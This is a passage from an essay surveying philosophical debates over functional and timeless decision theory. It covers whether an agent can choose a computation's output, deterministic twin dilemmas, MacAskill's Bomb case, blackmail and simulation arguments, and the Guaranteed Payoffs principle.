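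*Operationalizing FDT* then proposes a way to find the graph. Statisticians test causal graphs partly by checking which variables become independent once the values of others are known. The essay applies the same test to mathematical facts. The agent writes down an intuitive guess about which facts depend on which, compares it with her probabilities, and revises the guess until the two fit. A fact she already knows has a probability of 1 and reveals nothing about dependence, so she may have to return to what she believed before she knew it. Alternatively, she can count two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share parts. One reader objected that shared parts could reveal only positive dependence, since a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove.

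The essay also has the agent stop updating on her observations. Otherwise she might count her copies twice, once by treating her own existence as evidence that there are many of them and again by crediting herself with everything they do. Not updating makes the theory more like UDT than TDT.

The author admits that a proper formalization would not need the initial guess. It is hard to say how much depends on the guess, because tests of independence can leave the direction of an arrow open. If the graph contains only the agent's output and the prediction, an arrow in either direction fits the same probabilities. Yet the agent should take one box if the arrow runs from her output to the prediction, and both boxes if it runs the other way. The author expects that some further dependence in a richer graph would usually reveal the direction. An agent could then calculate whether a prediction depends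 on her output instead of relying on intuition, but the essay does not do this calculation for Newcomb's problem.

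## Whether an agent can choose the output of an abstract computation

An agent with a complete and accurate graph of what depends on what could still wonder what entitles her to set one of its nodes. The node stands for the output of her decision function, and that output is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 71 and 12, which nobody chooses.

### A fixed output

Let f be the agent's decision function, and let x be all the beliefs, desires and observations that go into her decision. Suppose that f(x) is "one box". The puzzle is then as follows:

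1. It is a necessary truth that f(x) is "one box".
2. Nobody has a choice about whether a necessary truth is true.
3. Therefore the agent has no choice about whether f(x) is "one box".

Yet TDT tells her to decide as though she controlled f(x).

The argument resembles an old one against free will. If the world is deterministic, the distant past and the laws of nature together settle everything that anyone does. Nobody has a choice about the past or the laws, so it seems that nobody has a choice about her acts either. Compatibilists reply that a person chooses freely if her act comes from her own deliberation in the right way, even if someone who knew enough physics could have predicted it before she was born. Defenders of the timeless theories say much the same about outputs. The value of f(x) is fixed, but the agent goes through the steps that lead to it when she deliberates, and she does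 not know the value until she finishes.

In a LessWrong discussion of Newcomb's problem, a defender of the theory compared an agent's decision to the answer a calculator gives when someone enters 71 + 12. A critic replied that it makes no sense to ask whether the calculator *should* show 83 or 84. The defender later asked the critic to imagine that engineers had uploaded a person to a data centre. Her thinking would then be a program whose result was fixed from the start. She would still weigh considerations and make up her mind, which is what people ordinarily mean by choosing. The defender concluded that choosing does not require the kind of ability to do otherwise that programs lack.

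The critic is right about calculators, but an agent's function, unlike addition, compares options and returns the one it ranks highest. If box B could hold at most $500, the same function would return "both boxes", so its output responds to the agent's reasons. However, a smaller prize is a different input. The example therefore shows only that f gives different answers to different problems, and f(x) itself still could not have been different. Defenders have to accept this and say that choosing an output requires only that the agent's own reasoning produces it and that she does not know it in advance.

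### Telling an agent what she will do

Suppose a predictor tells the agent what she is going to do, and she would enjoy proving him wrong. If he says she will pick the number 5, she picks 6. Write f(x, p) for her choice after she hears the prediction p. For a contrary agent facing Newcomb's boxes, f(x, "one box") is "both boxes" and f(x, "both boxes") is "one box", so any prediction he announced would be false. This is a diagonal argument, named after a method mathematicians use to construct something that differs from every item on a list.

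The predictor can still be right every time if he keeps his predictions secret from the agent. There is no contradiction, because announcing a prediction changes the input. f(x) keeps its value, but once the agent has heard the prediction p, she computes f(x, p) instead. Defenders take this to show that a fixed output does not compel the agent. Predictors can know what she will do, but they have to derive it from her reasoning and cannot use it to dictate her choice.

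This argument removes one worry about fixed outputs, but it does not show that the agent chooses anything. An electrician could wire two lamps so that naming one keeps it dark and lights the other. Any announcement to this machine of which lamp will light would also be false, yet nobody thinks the machine chooses. A causal theorist can also accept the whole argument, since it is about the agent's own act. The agent may settle what she does without settling what a predictor thought yesterday.

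### Deterministic twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that she can settle both, using a stricter version of the twin dilemma. His agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the copy far away, and give both systems exactly the same simulated surroundings, including a whiteboard and markers. Each system can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. They are so far apart that even a signal traveling at the speed of light could not reach one system with the other's choice before it makes its own.

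Whatever the system writes on its whiteboard also appears on its copy's. If someone offered it $10 million to make the boards differ, it would fail, however whimsically it behaved. Barring a malfunction, either both systems get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. Carlsmith thinks that the system in effect controls what its copy does, and that defecting would be "totally crazy".

He also objects that, under CDT, the system compares sums of money it has no reason to expect. Suppose the system is 99% confident that its copy will defect. By CDT's formula, cooperating is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and defecting is worth $11,000. But the system knows that if it cooperates, it should expect $1,000,000.

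The system's control seems to reach into the past as well. Suppose the authorities copied it on Monday and it chooses on Friday. If someone takes an unaltered record of its state on Monday and runs it forward with the same inputs, it will do whatever the system did on Friday. So on Friday the system decides what its state on Monday was going to lead to. Like Yudkowsky, Carlsmith denies that this changes the past. He reverses the argument against free will. If the system is free to cooperate or defect, and only one of these is compatible with its past, then in some sense it is free to choose its past.

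One reader imagined a system that follows this reasoning until the last moment and then defects for the extra $1,000. That cannot work, because the copy also defects at the last moment. The reader's better objection was that whoever made the copies controls them both. Another reader suggested that the past controls the agent and her acts are merely correlated with it. Carlsmith replied that he was not especially attached to the word "control" and cared mainly about rejecting CDT.

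Without that word, the case supports EDT as much as it supports TDT. EDT also tells the system to cooperate, and the twins' shared physical history from the copying explains why they match, without a mathematical function. A function seems more useful when two machines run the same program by coincidence, as in Barnett's example of the two students, whose whiteboards would also match. But an evidential theorist who knew about the coincidence would again recommend cooperation, without saying that either machine had chosen the function's output.

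Carlsmith has several reservations of his own. He thinks the sense of control is strongest when the match holds however the agent behaves. He imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money. The player feints towards one box, spins around with her eyes shut, or lets the number of letters in a sentence decide, and the predictor is right every time. After enough rounds, she feels that she decides what is in the box. In the smoking lesion case, the correlation survives such practice less easily. For it to hold when half the population has the lesion, a player who refrained from smoking in a million practice lives would have to be born without the lesion every time, and the proportion of people with lesions would have to follow her choices. Carlsmith suspects that the correlation would break down, and he expects the same of many versions of Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma.

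Carlsmith is also unsure what should replace CDT. He finds EDT attractive but thinks it gives bad advice in some blackmail cases. He is also wary of acting on these ideas in ordinary life. For example, someone who reads about a prison camp in the First World War may hope that the guards were kind. She and the guards, as human beings, reason somewhat alike, so perhaps her being kinder today is slight evidence that they were kinder then. Carlsmith asks whether it would be crazy to act for this reason. He notes that people who reason in such unusual ways are less like everyone else, which weakens the correlation.

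### The illusion of control

Causal theorists have an explanation of why this kind of control seems real. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always have the same contents. Both hold $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take Lefty, and $10 if he expected her to take Righty. She is certain he was right. Under EDT, Lefty is worth $100 and Righty $10, so she should pay up to $90 to take Lefty. A TDT agent would do the same if the prediction depended on her output. Under CDT, it makes no difference which box she takes.

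As the agent leans towards taking Lefty, she grows more confident that the boxes hold $100. Gallow thinks the agent controls how confident she ought to be, and mistakes this for control over the money. He suggests considering how the choice looks to a friend who can see into the boxes. If each box holds $100 and she pays $90 to take Lefty, the friend sees her waste the $90.

This seems persuasive for Lefty and Righty, but Gallow stipulates that the agent has no control over the contents, which someone like Carlsmith would dispute. The friend is also less helpful in the case of the deterministic twins. Suppose he has seen the copy send its $1,000,000. He can tell the system that it would gain another $1,000 by defecting, but he knows that the two always act alike, so he also knows that the system is about to cooperate and the defection he describes will not happen. A causal theorist will say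 that the friend can see a mistake coming, while Carlsmith will say that the friend is comparing the actual outcome with one that was never available.

### Whether Newcomb's problem poses a decision

Some people think that both sides are wrong to look for the right choice. One writer on LessWrong argued that Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical only because it asks for a free choice where none is possible. Predicting that someone will get out of bed tomorrow does not show that she lacks freedom, because she is not trying to prove the prediction wrong. But suppose she will win $100,000 unless a predictor correctly guesses, more than 75% of the time over a month, which side of the bed she will get out of. If the predictor succeeds, the writer concludes that she was not choosing freely. By this test, an agent whose choice can be reliably predicted has no decision to make in Newcomb's problem,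 and can only hope that she is the sort of person who takes one box. If she does have a free choice, she should take both.

The test seems to measure the wrong ability. The person in bed has shown that she cannot act randomly, but she may still be able to act on her reasons. Someone who always chooses what she thinks best may be very easy to predict. The test is also hard to pass. EDT and CDT conflict in Newcomb's problem once the predictor is slightly better than a coin toss, so an agent would not count as free if anyone could reliably predict her choices with 51% accuracy.

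The writer added that an agent who is unsure whether she is free should take both boxes, because if her act is predetermined, it does not matter what she feels she is choosing. This repeats the mistake of the student who sees no point in studying because he will either pass or fail. If he passes, it may well be because he studied. Likewise, if an agent's act is predetermined, her deliberation may be part of what causes it.

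Several philosophers have reached a similar conclusion in other ways. *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006) calls their position the "no box" view. It holds that Newcomb's problem is ill-formed or incoherent, and that it is a mistake to think there is a right choice. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, is the view's most surprising supporter. He had long accepted that Newcomb problems were real decisions, but in 2004 he renounced this and compared them to Escher's staircase, on which a person who keeps climbing ends up where she started.

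Jeffrey argued that an agent in a Newcomb problem has so much evidence about how acts and outcomes go together that she cannot see her choice as a cause of the outcome, and so cannot see herself as choosing freely. James Joyce replied in a 2007 article that Jeffrey overlooked how closely an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are tied to what causes those acts. Suppose she knows that 90% of people like her take one box. As she makes up her mind to take both, her decision becomes much better evidence about what she will do than the statistic. Her decision can therefore outweigh any evidence she started with, and in this sense she is free to believe what she likes about her own acts.

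Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and counterexamples to EDT. His argument partly supports the timeless theorists, because it defends the agent's right to treat her choice as open when a good predictor has already foreseen it, which both he and they need. But on his account she settles only her act, and he recommends taking both boxes.

### Whether CDT also imagines the impossible

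Yudkowsky and Soares instead answer that CDT faces the puzzle too. In a deterministic world an agent will do only one thing, yet CDT has her compare several acts. If an FDT agent cannot control a function because it has only one possible output, then by the same reasoning a deterministic CDT agent cannot control her act. They conclude that difficulties about control cannot decide between the theories.

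Yudkowsky and Soares also make the stronger accusation that CDT fails because it relies on "impossible interventions", in which the act varies while everything that matches it stays the same. For example, suppose a CDT agent called Carl has just taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and is leaving with $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken only box B, Carl says he would have left with nothing, because it was empty. But this could only have happened if the perfect predictor had made a mistake.

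In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that CDT changes the agent's physical act "while holding fixed the behavior of the agent's decision function", and asks who has ever said that. He says that when causal theorists consider what would happen if an agent took one box, they imagine a situation in which her decision function also tells her to take one box. He thinks that Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of CDT certainly avoid impossible suppositions, and that Pearl's plausibly does.

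Bentham's Bulldog adds that CDT does not hold the world's initial conditions fixed, so an agent following CDT never supposes that they rule out the act she is considering. But CDT normally holds fixed whatever an act does not cause, and that includes the initial conditions. If determinism is true, a causal theorist who imagines someone acting differently must also imagine a different past or different laws of nature.

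Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes two ways to imagine an agent acting differently. Lewis kept the past as it was until shortly before the act, then allowed a small "miracle", a violation of the actual laws that leads the agent to act differently. Other philosophers keep the laws and let the whole past be slightly different. Both situations are possible, because the laws and the past could have been different. A neuron could have fired a moment later, for example. After Lewis's miracle, an agent who actually takes both boxes might compute a different function, or she might make a mistake while computing her own. Schwarz is therefore right that CDT need not suppose anything logically impossible. FDT does, because f(x) could not have had another value, and this gives a critic a principled reason to treat the two kinds of control differently.

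### Bets on the past

A weaker form of the complaint still holds. Even if CDT's suppositions are possible, CDT sometimes has an agent give weight to situations she is certain she is not in. Arif Ahmed has devised bets in which doing this loses her money. In one that Kment discusses, the agent is certain that the world is deterministic, and she can either raise her arm or keep it down. Her winnings depend on which action the laws of nature and yesterday's state of the universe made inevitable.

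| | Yesterday made it inevitable that she keeps her arm down | Yesterday made it inevitable that she raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Keep arm down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If she raises her arm, yesterday's state made that inevitable, and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, she wins $1. But her act does not cause yesterday's state, so Lewis's version of CDT uses the same probability p for the first column whichever act she considers. Raising her arm is worth p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1, or 11p − 1 in dollars, and keeping it down is worth p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10, or 11p − 10. Under CDT, she should therefore raise her arm, by a margin of $9, even though she is certain to lose $1 if she does.

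In another of Ahmed's cases, an agent is confident that a deterministic law L is true. She can affirm or deny L, and wants only to say something true. Lewis's kind of CDT rates denying L at least as highly as affirming it, because if she is in fact going to affirm L, she could have denied it only if L had been broken, and then her denial would have been true. Causal theorists can avoid the results in both cases by holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary, but Kment constructs a further bet that this version of CDT gets wrong.

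Kment proposes instead that an agent should hold fixed all the facts that her decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. She should therefore use EDT if those facts determine her act and CDT if they do not. If she is unsure whether they do, she should average the two, weighting each by the probability she assigns to its case. Kment takes no position on whether an agent is free if her act is determined.

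On this view, Carlsmith's system should cooperate with its copy, and nobody has to choose the output of a function. But the view is a problem for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's verdicts, because an agent who is certain of determinism should also use EDT in the smoking lesion case, where whether she may smoke then depends on whether the tickle defence works. A TDT agent smokes whether or not it works. She can also win Ahmed's bet by keeping her arm down, if her graph has an arrow from the output of her computation to the fact about what yesterday made inevitable. This is perhaps the most natural place for such an arrow, because that fact is partly about what her own reasoning would conclude.

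### Metaphysical assumptions

Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to stay out of these disputes. They compare the situations an FDT agent imagines to notes on scratch paper, which help her decide and need not describe anything real. They say an agent can follow the theory without adopting any doctrine of free will or view about "what an agent 'really' can and cannot do".

The LessWrong contributor who suggested the name "commitment theory" argued in another 2026 post that FDT cannot be this neutral. Suppose someone creates an AI and blackmails it immediately, before it can commit to anything. Everyone agrees that it would have been good to be an AI that visibly refuses to pay, but this one already faces the threat. In the contributor's view, refusing makes sense only if the AI accepts something that most people do not, for instance that it can affect the past, that its own situation might turn out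 to be impossible, or that it should care about alternative realities. The contributor is sympathetic to such ideas but complains that FDT's supporters leave them unstated and argue instead about payoffs and the meaning of "rational".

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that people use probabilities without believing in branching universes, and that a CDT agent in a deterministic world compares acts she will never perform without thinking they are real. Another said that a person might count an act as good if it belongs to the most successful strategy, and have ordinary views about everything else. The contributor asked in what sense refusing is the most successful strategy for an AI that someone is already blackmailing.

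The readers are right that an agent can use a supposition without believing it, as a chess player does when she considers a move she will reject. But this does not explain why the AI should decide by comparing different outputs of its function, given that it will be ruined if it refuses. Explaining that requires some account of what the AI determines by deciding, which is at least partly a metaphysical question.

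Wei Dai commented that his first post on UDT had been "pretty explicit about its metaphysical assumptions", and the contributor agreed. In that post the agent is a program, S, which the world calls at various points. If the agent is the program, she acts wherever the world calls S, and deciding is just fixing the output of S. If she is a human whose brain happens to run S, she acts in only one place and needs a further reason to count what happens in the other places as her doing.

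## Whether to act against what you can see

If a decision settles what happens wherever the same computation runs, an agent may have to accept a worse outcome where she is to get a better one elsewhere. When she can see what a predictor has already done, she can be sure that she is making her own situation worse. An FDT agent does this in the transparent Newcomb problem, where she gives up $1,000, and in a case devised by MacAskill, where she dies.

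### Guaranteed Payoffs and the bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. It applies when a decision-maker is certain which state of nature she is in and what utility each act would bring. She then "should choose the action that maximises utility", without needing to calculate expected utilities. Some Bayesians think nobody should be completely certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill answers that a person is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a very similar principle would require only near-certainty.

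In his case, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who fails only once in a trillion trillion times, ran a simulation of her to see which box she would choose. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted Right, and put nothing there if he predicted Left. He left a note explaining that he predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. She knows she will never meet another agent or face another situation in which anyone has predicted her acts.

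Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too and there would be no bomb. TDT gives the same result if it applies to the bomb as Yudkowsky applies it to the hitchhiker's rescue. Yudkowsky and Soares accept, in a passage MacAskill quotes, that such a choice can mean "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations".

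Suppose burning to death would be as bad for her as losing D dollars. An agent with a policy of taking Left faces a bomb only when the predictor errs, so the policy has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × D dollars. A policy of taking Right costs about $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output in dollars. If D is a trillion, the policy of taking Left costs her a trillionth of a dollar on average. But once she sees the bomb, taking Left costs her the full trillion dollars, while taking Right still costs $100.

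*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a general reason to go by the policy. An agent who chooses a policy can always pick one that responds to each observation just as an updating agent would, but an updating agent cannot always do what the best policy requires. Choosing policies can therefore never do worse, judged before any observation. MacAskill's principle, however, is about what to do later, when the agent has seen which outcome she got.

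Guaranteed Payoffs is weaker than Could-Have-Done-Better, Arif Ahmed's name for the principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses this principle, under which a person should not choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. It rules out one-boxing even when box B is opaque, since two boxes always hold $1,000 more. Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply there, because the agent does not know whether the million is in the box, so an evidential theorist can accept it. Ahmed also argues that any reason to accept Could-Have-Done-Better for single acts is a reason to accept it for sequences of acts, and CDT appears to violate the version for sequences.

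Several of MacAskill's readers replied that Guaranteed Payoffs would also stop the rescued hitchhiker from paying, and that someone who followed it could not make credible promises. They are right, but MacAskill already holds that it can be rational to become trustworthy and still irrational to do what a trustworthy person would do. Anyone who feels sure that the hitchhiker should pay has a reason to reject the principle, though MacAskill can answer that burning to death for nothing is a much clearer mistake than keeping $1,000.

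### Blackmail for a dollar

Schwarz's blackmail victim, who can avoid ruin by paying $1, is in a similar position. Schwarz added a clarification to *On Functional Decision Theory* that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. This matters because an infallible blackmailer would never threaten someone who would refuse, so no such person could face the choice.

The error rate also affects what FDT recommends. In 2022 a reader pointed out that an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Suppose that the blackmailer demands $1, that ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and that he threatens only people he expects to pay. If he is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of refusing costs 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 on average and a policy of paying costs 0.99 × $1 = $0.99, so the FDT agent pays. If he is wrong once in a million times, refusing costs $0.10 and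 paying costs about $1, so the agent refuses. The advice changes at an error rate of about one in 100,000. Schwarz agreed that the advice depends on the error rate, but replied that FDT still gives the advice he finds insane when the blackmailer is reliable enough.

Another reader suggested a case with no threat in it, which Schwarz restated. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 in wages, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she predicted what FDT would tell him to do, and that she paid him $20 because it amused her that FDT would have him return $9. Otherwise she would have paid him only $10. Fred ends up with $11 if FDT recommends returning the money and $10 if it recommends keeping it, so FDT tells him to return it. Yet the $20 is already in his wallet, and Alice cannot take any of it. The reader suspected that one-boxing sounds right in the transparent Newcomb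 problem partly because taking both boxes looks greedy. Fred would not be greedy to keep his wages, and returning the $9 has much less appeal.

### Procreation

In Schwarz's other case, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that he would not exist, and he would much rather exist miserably than not at all.

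Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children is worth 80, and never existing is worth 0. Let p be the probability that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommends having no children, his expected utility is (1 − p) × 100. If it recommends having them, his expected utility is 80. FDT therefore recommends having children if p is above 0.2, even though he already exists. CDT and EDT recommend against it, since he will be alive either way.

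Two readers objected that the story is incoherent. The father would have had children for this reason only if his own existence had depended on *his* father's choice, and so on back through the generations. But some first ancestor did not owe his existence to such a choice. Under FDT, he would have remained childless, and there would have been no family. Schwarz answered that he had not said the father faced the same choice, only that the son has reason to believe it, and that CDT and EDT can handle this belief without paradox.

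His answer seems right. Suppose every man in the family, including the first, has the same beliefs as the son. Only the first man is wrong about his father, even in a long family line. FDT works from an agent's beliefs, so the men all compute the same function on the same input, and all of them have children. The example is strange but possible, and each generation is unhappy because it follows FDT.

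### The rarity of the bomb

Defenders of FDT most often reply that an agent who would take Left would almost never end up in Bomb as described. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) points out that she keeps her life and her $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor and now calls the bet irrational. Another of MacAskill's readers compares it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed.

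This reply defends taking Left in the case as MacAskill wrote it. The comparisons are weak, though, because the agent in front of the bomb still has a choice to make, while the gambler and the passengers do not. She is more like a passenger who sees an engine on fire while the plane is still at the gate. That passenger should get off, even though the odds were excellent when she bought her ticket.

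The bomb is also rare only for people who would take Left, since those who would take Right nearly always find one. If an agent starts with even odds on which sort of person she is, seeing the bomb should make her a trillion trillion times more confident that she will take Right than Left. In the discussion below *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, its author granted that, given the prediction, "I apparently Right-box", but still maintained that Left was the correct decision. A critic asked "if you're so rational, why are you dead?" of anyone who does take Left, and found the author's two statements contradictory.

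If no predictor had been involved, FDT would recommend paying the $100, just as Demski's standard allows a person to take both boxes she finds in the street. Demski thinks how an agent came to face a choice can matter in this way, while Schwarz denies that it usually does.

One reader thought that Bomb relies on a known weakness in human judgment. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although they take far larger risks for less. The reader proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, which changes the case but helps separate the principle from the horror. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, always taking Left costs $10 on average, while always taking Right costs $100. But an agent who sees the fine in Left loses $900 more by taking Left than by taking Right. FDT's advice to take Left anyway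 seems less monstrous here, but it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

### Whether Left gives up a sure gain

Soares (2022), in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, denies that theories like FDT pass up guaranteed payoffs. He compares the charge to a causal theorist's complaint that an agent who cooperates in the twin dilemma gives up a sure $1,000. She would gain the $1,000 only if she defected while her twin cooperated, which cannot happen. Soares thinks the rescued hitchhiker makes the same mistake if he imagines keeping his money while safe in the city. He accepts that someone might fairly call it crazy to imagine oneself back in the desert, but then the dispute is about what would happen, and both sides agree that one should take the better outcome.

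Soares handles fallible predictors by splitting a problem into two cases, according to whether the predictor reasoned correctly. In Bomb, if the predictor reasoned correctly, taking Left means there is no bomb and saves $100. If the predictor made a mistake, taking Left is fatal, but this case has a weight of only 10⁻²⁴, so his method favors Left. Soares thinks all the leading theories agree about how to combine the cases, so they disagree only about what to do when the predictor is accurate.

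Carlsmith, whose essay Soares was discussing, suggested a way for the hitchhiker to resist this. Since he is already in the city, keeping his money would show that he is in the case where the driver made a mistake, and in that case he should keep it. Soares answered that the hitchhiker has no control over whether the driver was accurate. In Bomb, however, the agent knows what the prediction was, so it was correct if she takes Right and wrong if she takes Left. To give a wrong prediction a weight of 10⁻²⁴ after she has seen the bomb, Soares has to assume that her choice does not change the odds of a mistake, which his opponents deny.

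Soares also argues that problems like this one reveal a choice to the agent before she makes it. Suppose you tell someone that she may have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and that she will choose the bonk. If she reaches for the cookie, she contradicts the description, and Soares thinks she cannot know what she would get until someone completes it. That seems fair for a perfect predictor. But MacAskill's predictor sometimes fails, so his description covers the case where the agent takes Left, and in that case she burns to death. Soares replies that a small chance of error should not make an enormous difference to what she does. His argument supports taking Left only for those who already accept his view of what would happen if she took it. Carlsmith remarked that saying false things about what would happen might be worse than violating Guaranteed Payoffs.

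### What the simulated agent sees

Dai pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's essay that the description of Bomb leaves out what the simulated agent sees. The best policy depends on this detail. An agent can respond differently to a bomb and to an empty box, so she has four possible policies. The table gives the expected cost of each, assuming the predictor misreads the simulation once in a trillion trillion times.

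| If Left holds a bomb | If Left is empty | Cost if the simulated agent sees a bomb | Cost if the simulated agent sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Take Left | 10⁻²⁴ × D | 10⁻²⁴ × D |
| Take Left | Take Right | About $100 + 10⁻²⁴ × D | About D |
| Take Right | Take Left | About $100 | 10⁻²² dollars |
| Take Right | Take Right | $100 | $100 |

If the simulated agent sees an empty box, she takes it, and the predictor almost always leaves the real box empty. In the rare case where the real agent finds a bomb, she can pay $100 to take Right without affecting the prediction. The best policy is then the one in the third row, and she should take Right under both UDT and CDT. The best policy includes taking Left when she sees a bomb only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

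The predictor's note in MacAskill's example causes a related problem. Readers of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) observed that the predictor could not always reveal his prediction truthfully and remain so accurate, because an agent who did the opposite of whatever he predicted would prove him wrong. Replacing the note with glass boxes would not help, since the agent could infer his prediction from seeing the bomb.

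These points show that MacAskill's description is incomplete, but they do not justify taking Left. His objection returns if we add the right detail, for example that the predictor simulated the agent in front of a bomb and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulated agent took Right. Under FDT, the agent should then take Left and burn, provided that D is below 10²⁶ dollars.

Some readers would take Right because they could never believe a predictor was so accurate. Suppose again that D is a trillion dollars. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that someone put a bomb in Left regardless of the agent's choice, a policy of taking Left costs $1,000 on average, and taking Right is better. A real person should probably reason this way and trust her eyes over a story about a dead predictor. But this reasoning changes the beliefs MacAskill gave the agent, so it doesn't answer his question.

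### Whether the agent might be the simulation

MacAskill says that the FDT agent takes Left knowing that she will burn. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that she knows this, because the simulated agent sees whatever the real one sees and neither can tell which one she is. If she is the simulated one, taking Left keeps the bomb out of the box and nobody burns.

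The essay compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss and may take a box. The box holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking it is worth $4,950 on average. The essay says it makes no sense to ask whether this person should take the box if the coin landed tails, because they cannot tell how it landed.

If this is right, even a causal theorist may have a reason to act as FDT recommends, as Christiano suggested about the hitchhiker. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace the idea back to at least 2005 and study it formally. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated, because it causes the predictor to fill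 the box, and loses $1,000 if she is real. By CDT's standard, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Cooper and colleagues note that this differs from Yudkowsky's approach. Their agent affects either her real choice or the prediction, whereas a TDT agent treats her output as settling both.

Bomb is less favourable to the idea. Suppose the simulated agent sees a bomb and cares about what happens to the real one. An agent who expects to take Left should be almost certain that she is simulated, since the simulated agent always sees a bomb and the real one almost never does. Taking Left then protects the real agent, with only a tiny risk of burning. But if the agent expects to take Right, the real agent almost always sees a bomb too, so she is about equally likely to be simulated or real. Switching to Left would save $100 if she is simulated and kill her if she is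 real. Under CDT, she should switch only if burning to death is no worse than losing $200.

CDT therefore allows each of them to do what she already expects to do. This fits the general results, which show that when a predictor works by simulation, CDT permits the policy that was best beforehand but may also permit others. Cooper and colleagues also describe problems in which CDT disagrees with the best policy under every reasonable view about which copy one might be.

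Bentham's Bulldog has two objections to this reply. First, the simulation need not be conscious, and if it isn't, anyone who is conscious knows that she is not the simulation. Second, decision theorists usually assume that agents are self-interested, and a self-interested simulation would not care what happens to the person in the real world. One of MacAskill's readers answered the first objection by suggesting that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. That claim is controversial, and MacAskill can avoid it by changing how the predictor works. If the predictor deduced the agent's choice by analysing her brain, she would have little reason to suspect that she was simulated, and under FDT she should still take Left.

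Dai took the second objection seriously. A selfish agent could reason that if she is simulated, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice matters to her only if she is real, and she should therefore take Right. UDT cannot represent such an agent because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". In effect, it makes her care about her copies. Dai thought this acceptable for an AI but a possible defect in a theory for human beings. A reader replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai answered that she might not have made any commitment, and that he did not know how to show her choice was wrong unless this kind of selfishness was itself a mistake.

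The reply therefore defends taking Left only if the simulated agent sees what the real agent sees, is conscious or at least indistinguishable from the real agent from the inside, and cares about the real agent. These details change the case. An agent who doubts that she is real is no longer certain what will happen if she takes Left, so Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply.

Some defenders go further and say that the person who sees the bomb might be merely hypothetical. One told Schwarz's readers that a person who refuses to pay a blackmailer is probably a counterfactual version of herself, in a world that is very unlikely or even inconsistent. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Another defender, commenting below *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, argued that a program has a definite output for the input "the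 sky is green" even if nobody ever gives it that input, and that a predictor can use that fact. This explains how a response to an imaginary bomb can matter, but it gives someone looking at a real bomb no reason to doubt that it is there.

### Loyalty to an earlier self

The contributor who proposed commitment theory imagines someone taking Left out of loyalty to her earlier self. She weeps and reaches for the other box, but finds she cannot go back on the policy she adopted when the odds were good. On this account her act is irrational, as keeping a ruinous promise can be, but it is understandable and perhaps admirable.

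This leaves the case unchanged and concedes the critics' verdict on it. It also requires a commitment, which MacAskill's agent never made. She might feel bound by what she *would* have promised, but people do not usually think they are bound by promises they did not make.

Even if she did make a commitment, it is unclear why it should still bind her. Someone who is owed a promise can normally release the person who made it, and here they are the same person, so she could release herself as soon as she saw the bomb. But if she were willing to do that, the predictor would have foreseen it and put a bomb in the box. The commitment therefore has value only if she would keep it even when doing so could no longer help her.

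## Whether better results can settle the dispute

People who would keep such a commitment are richer, on average, than people who wouldn't. Yudkowsky has long held that rational agents should win, meaning they should get more of what they want than other agents do. Yudkowsky and Soares give this argument the most weight and think FDT meets this standard.

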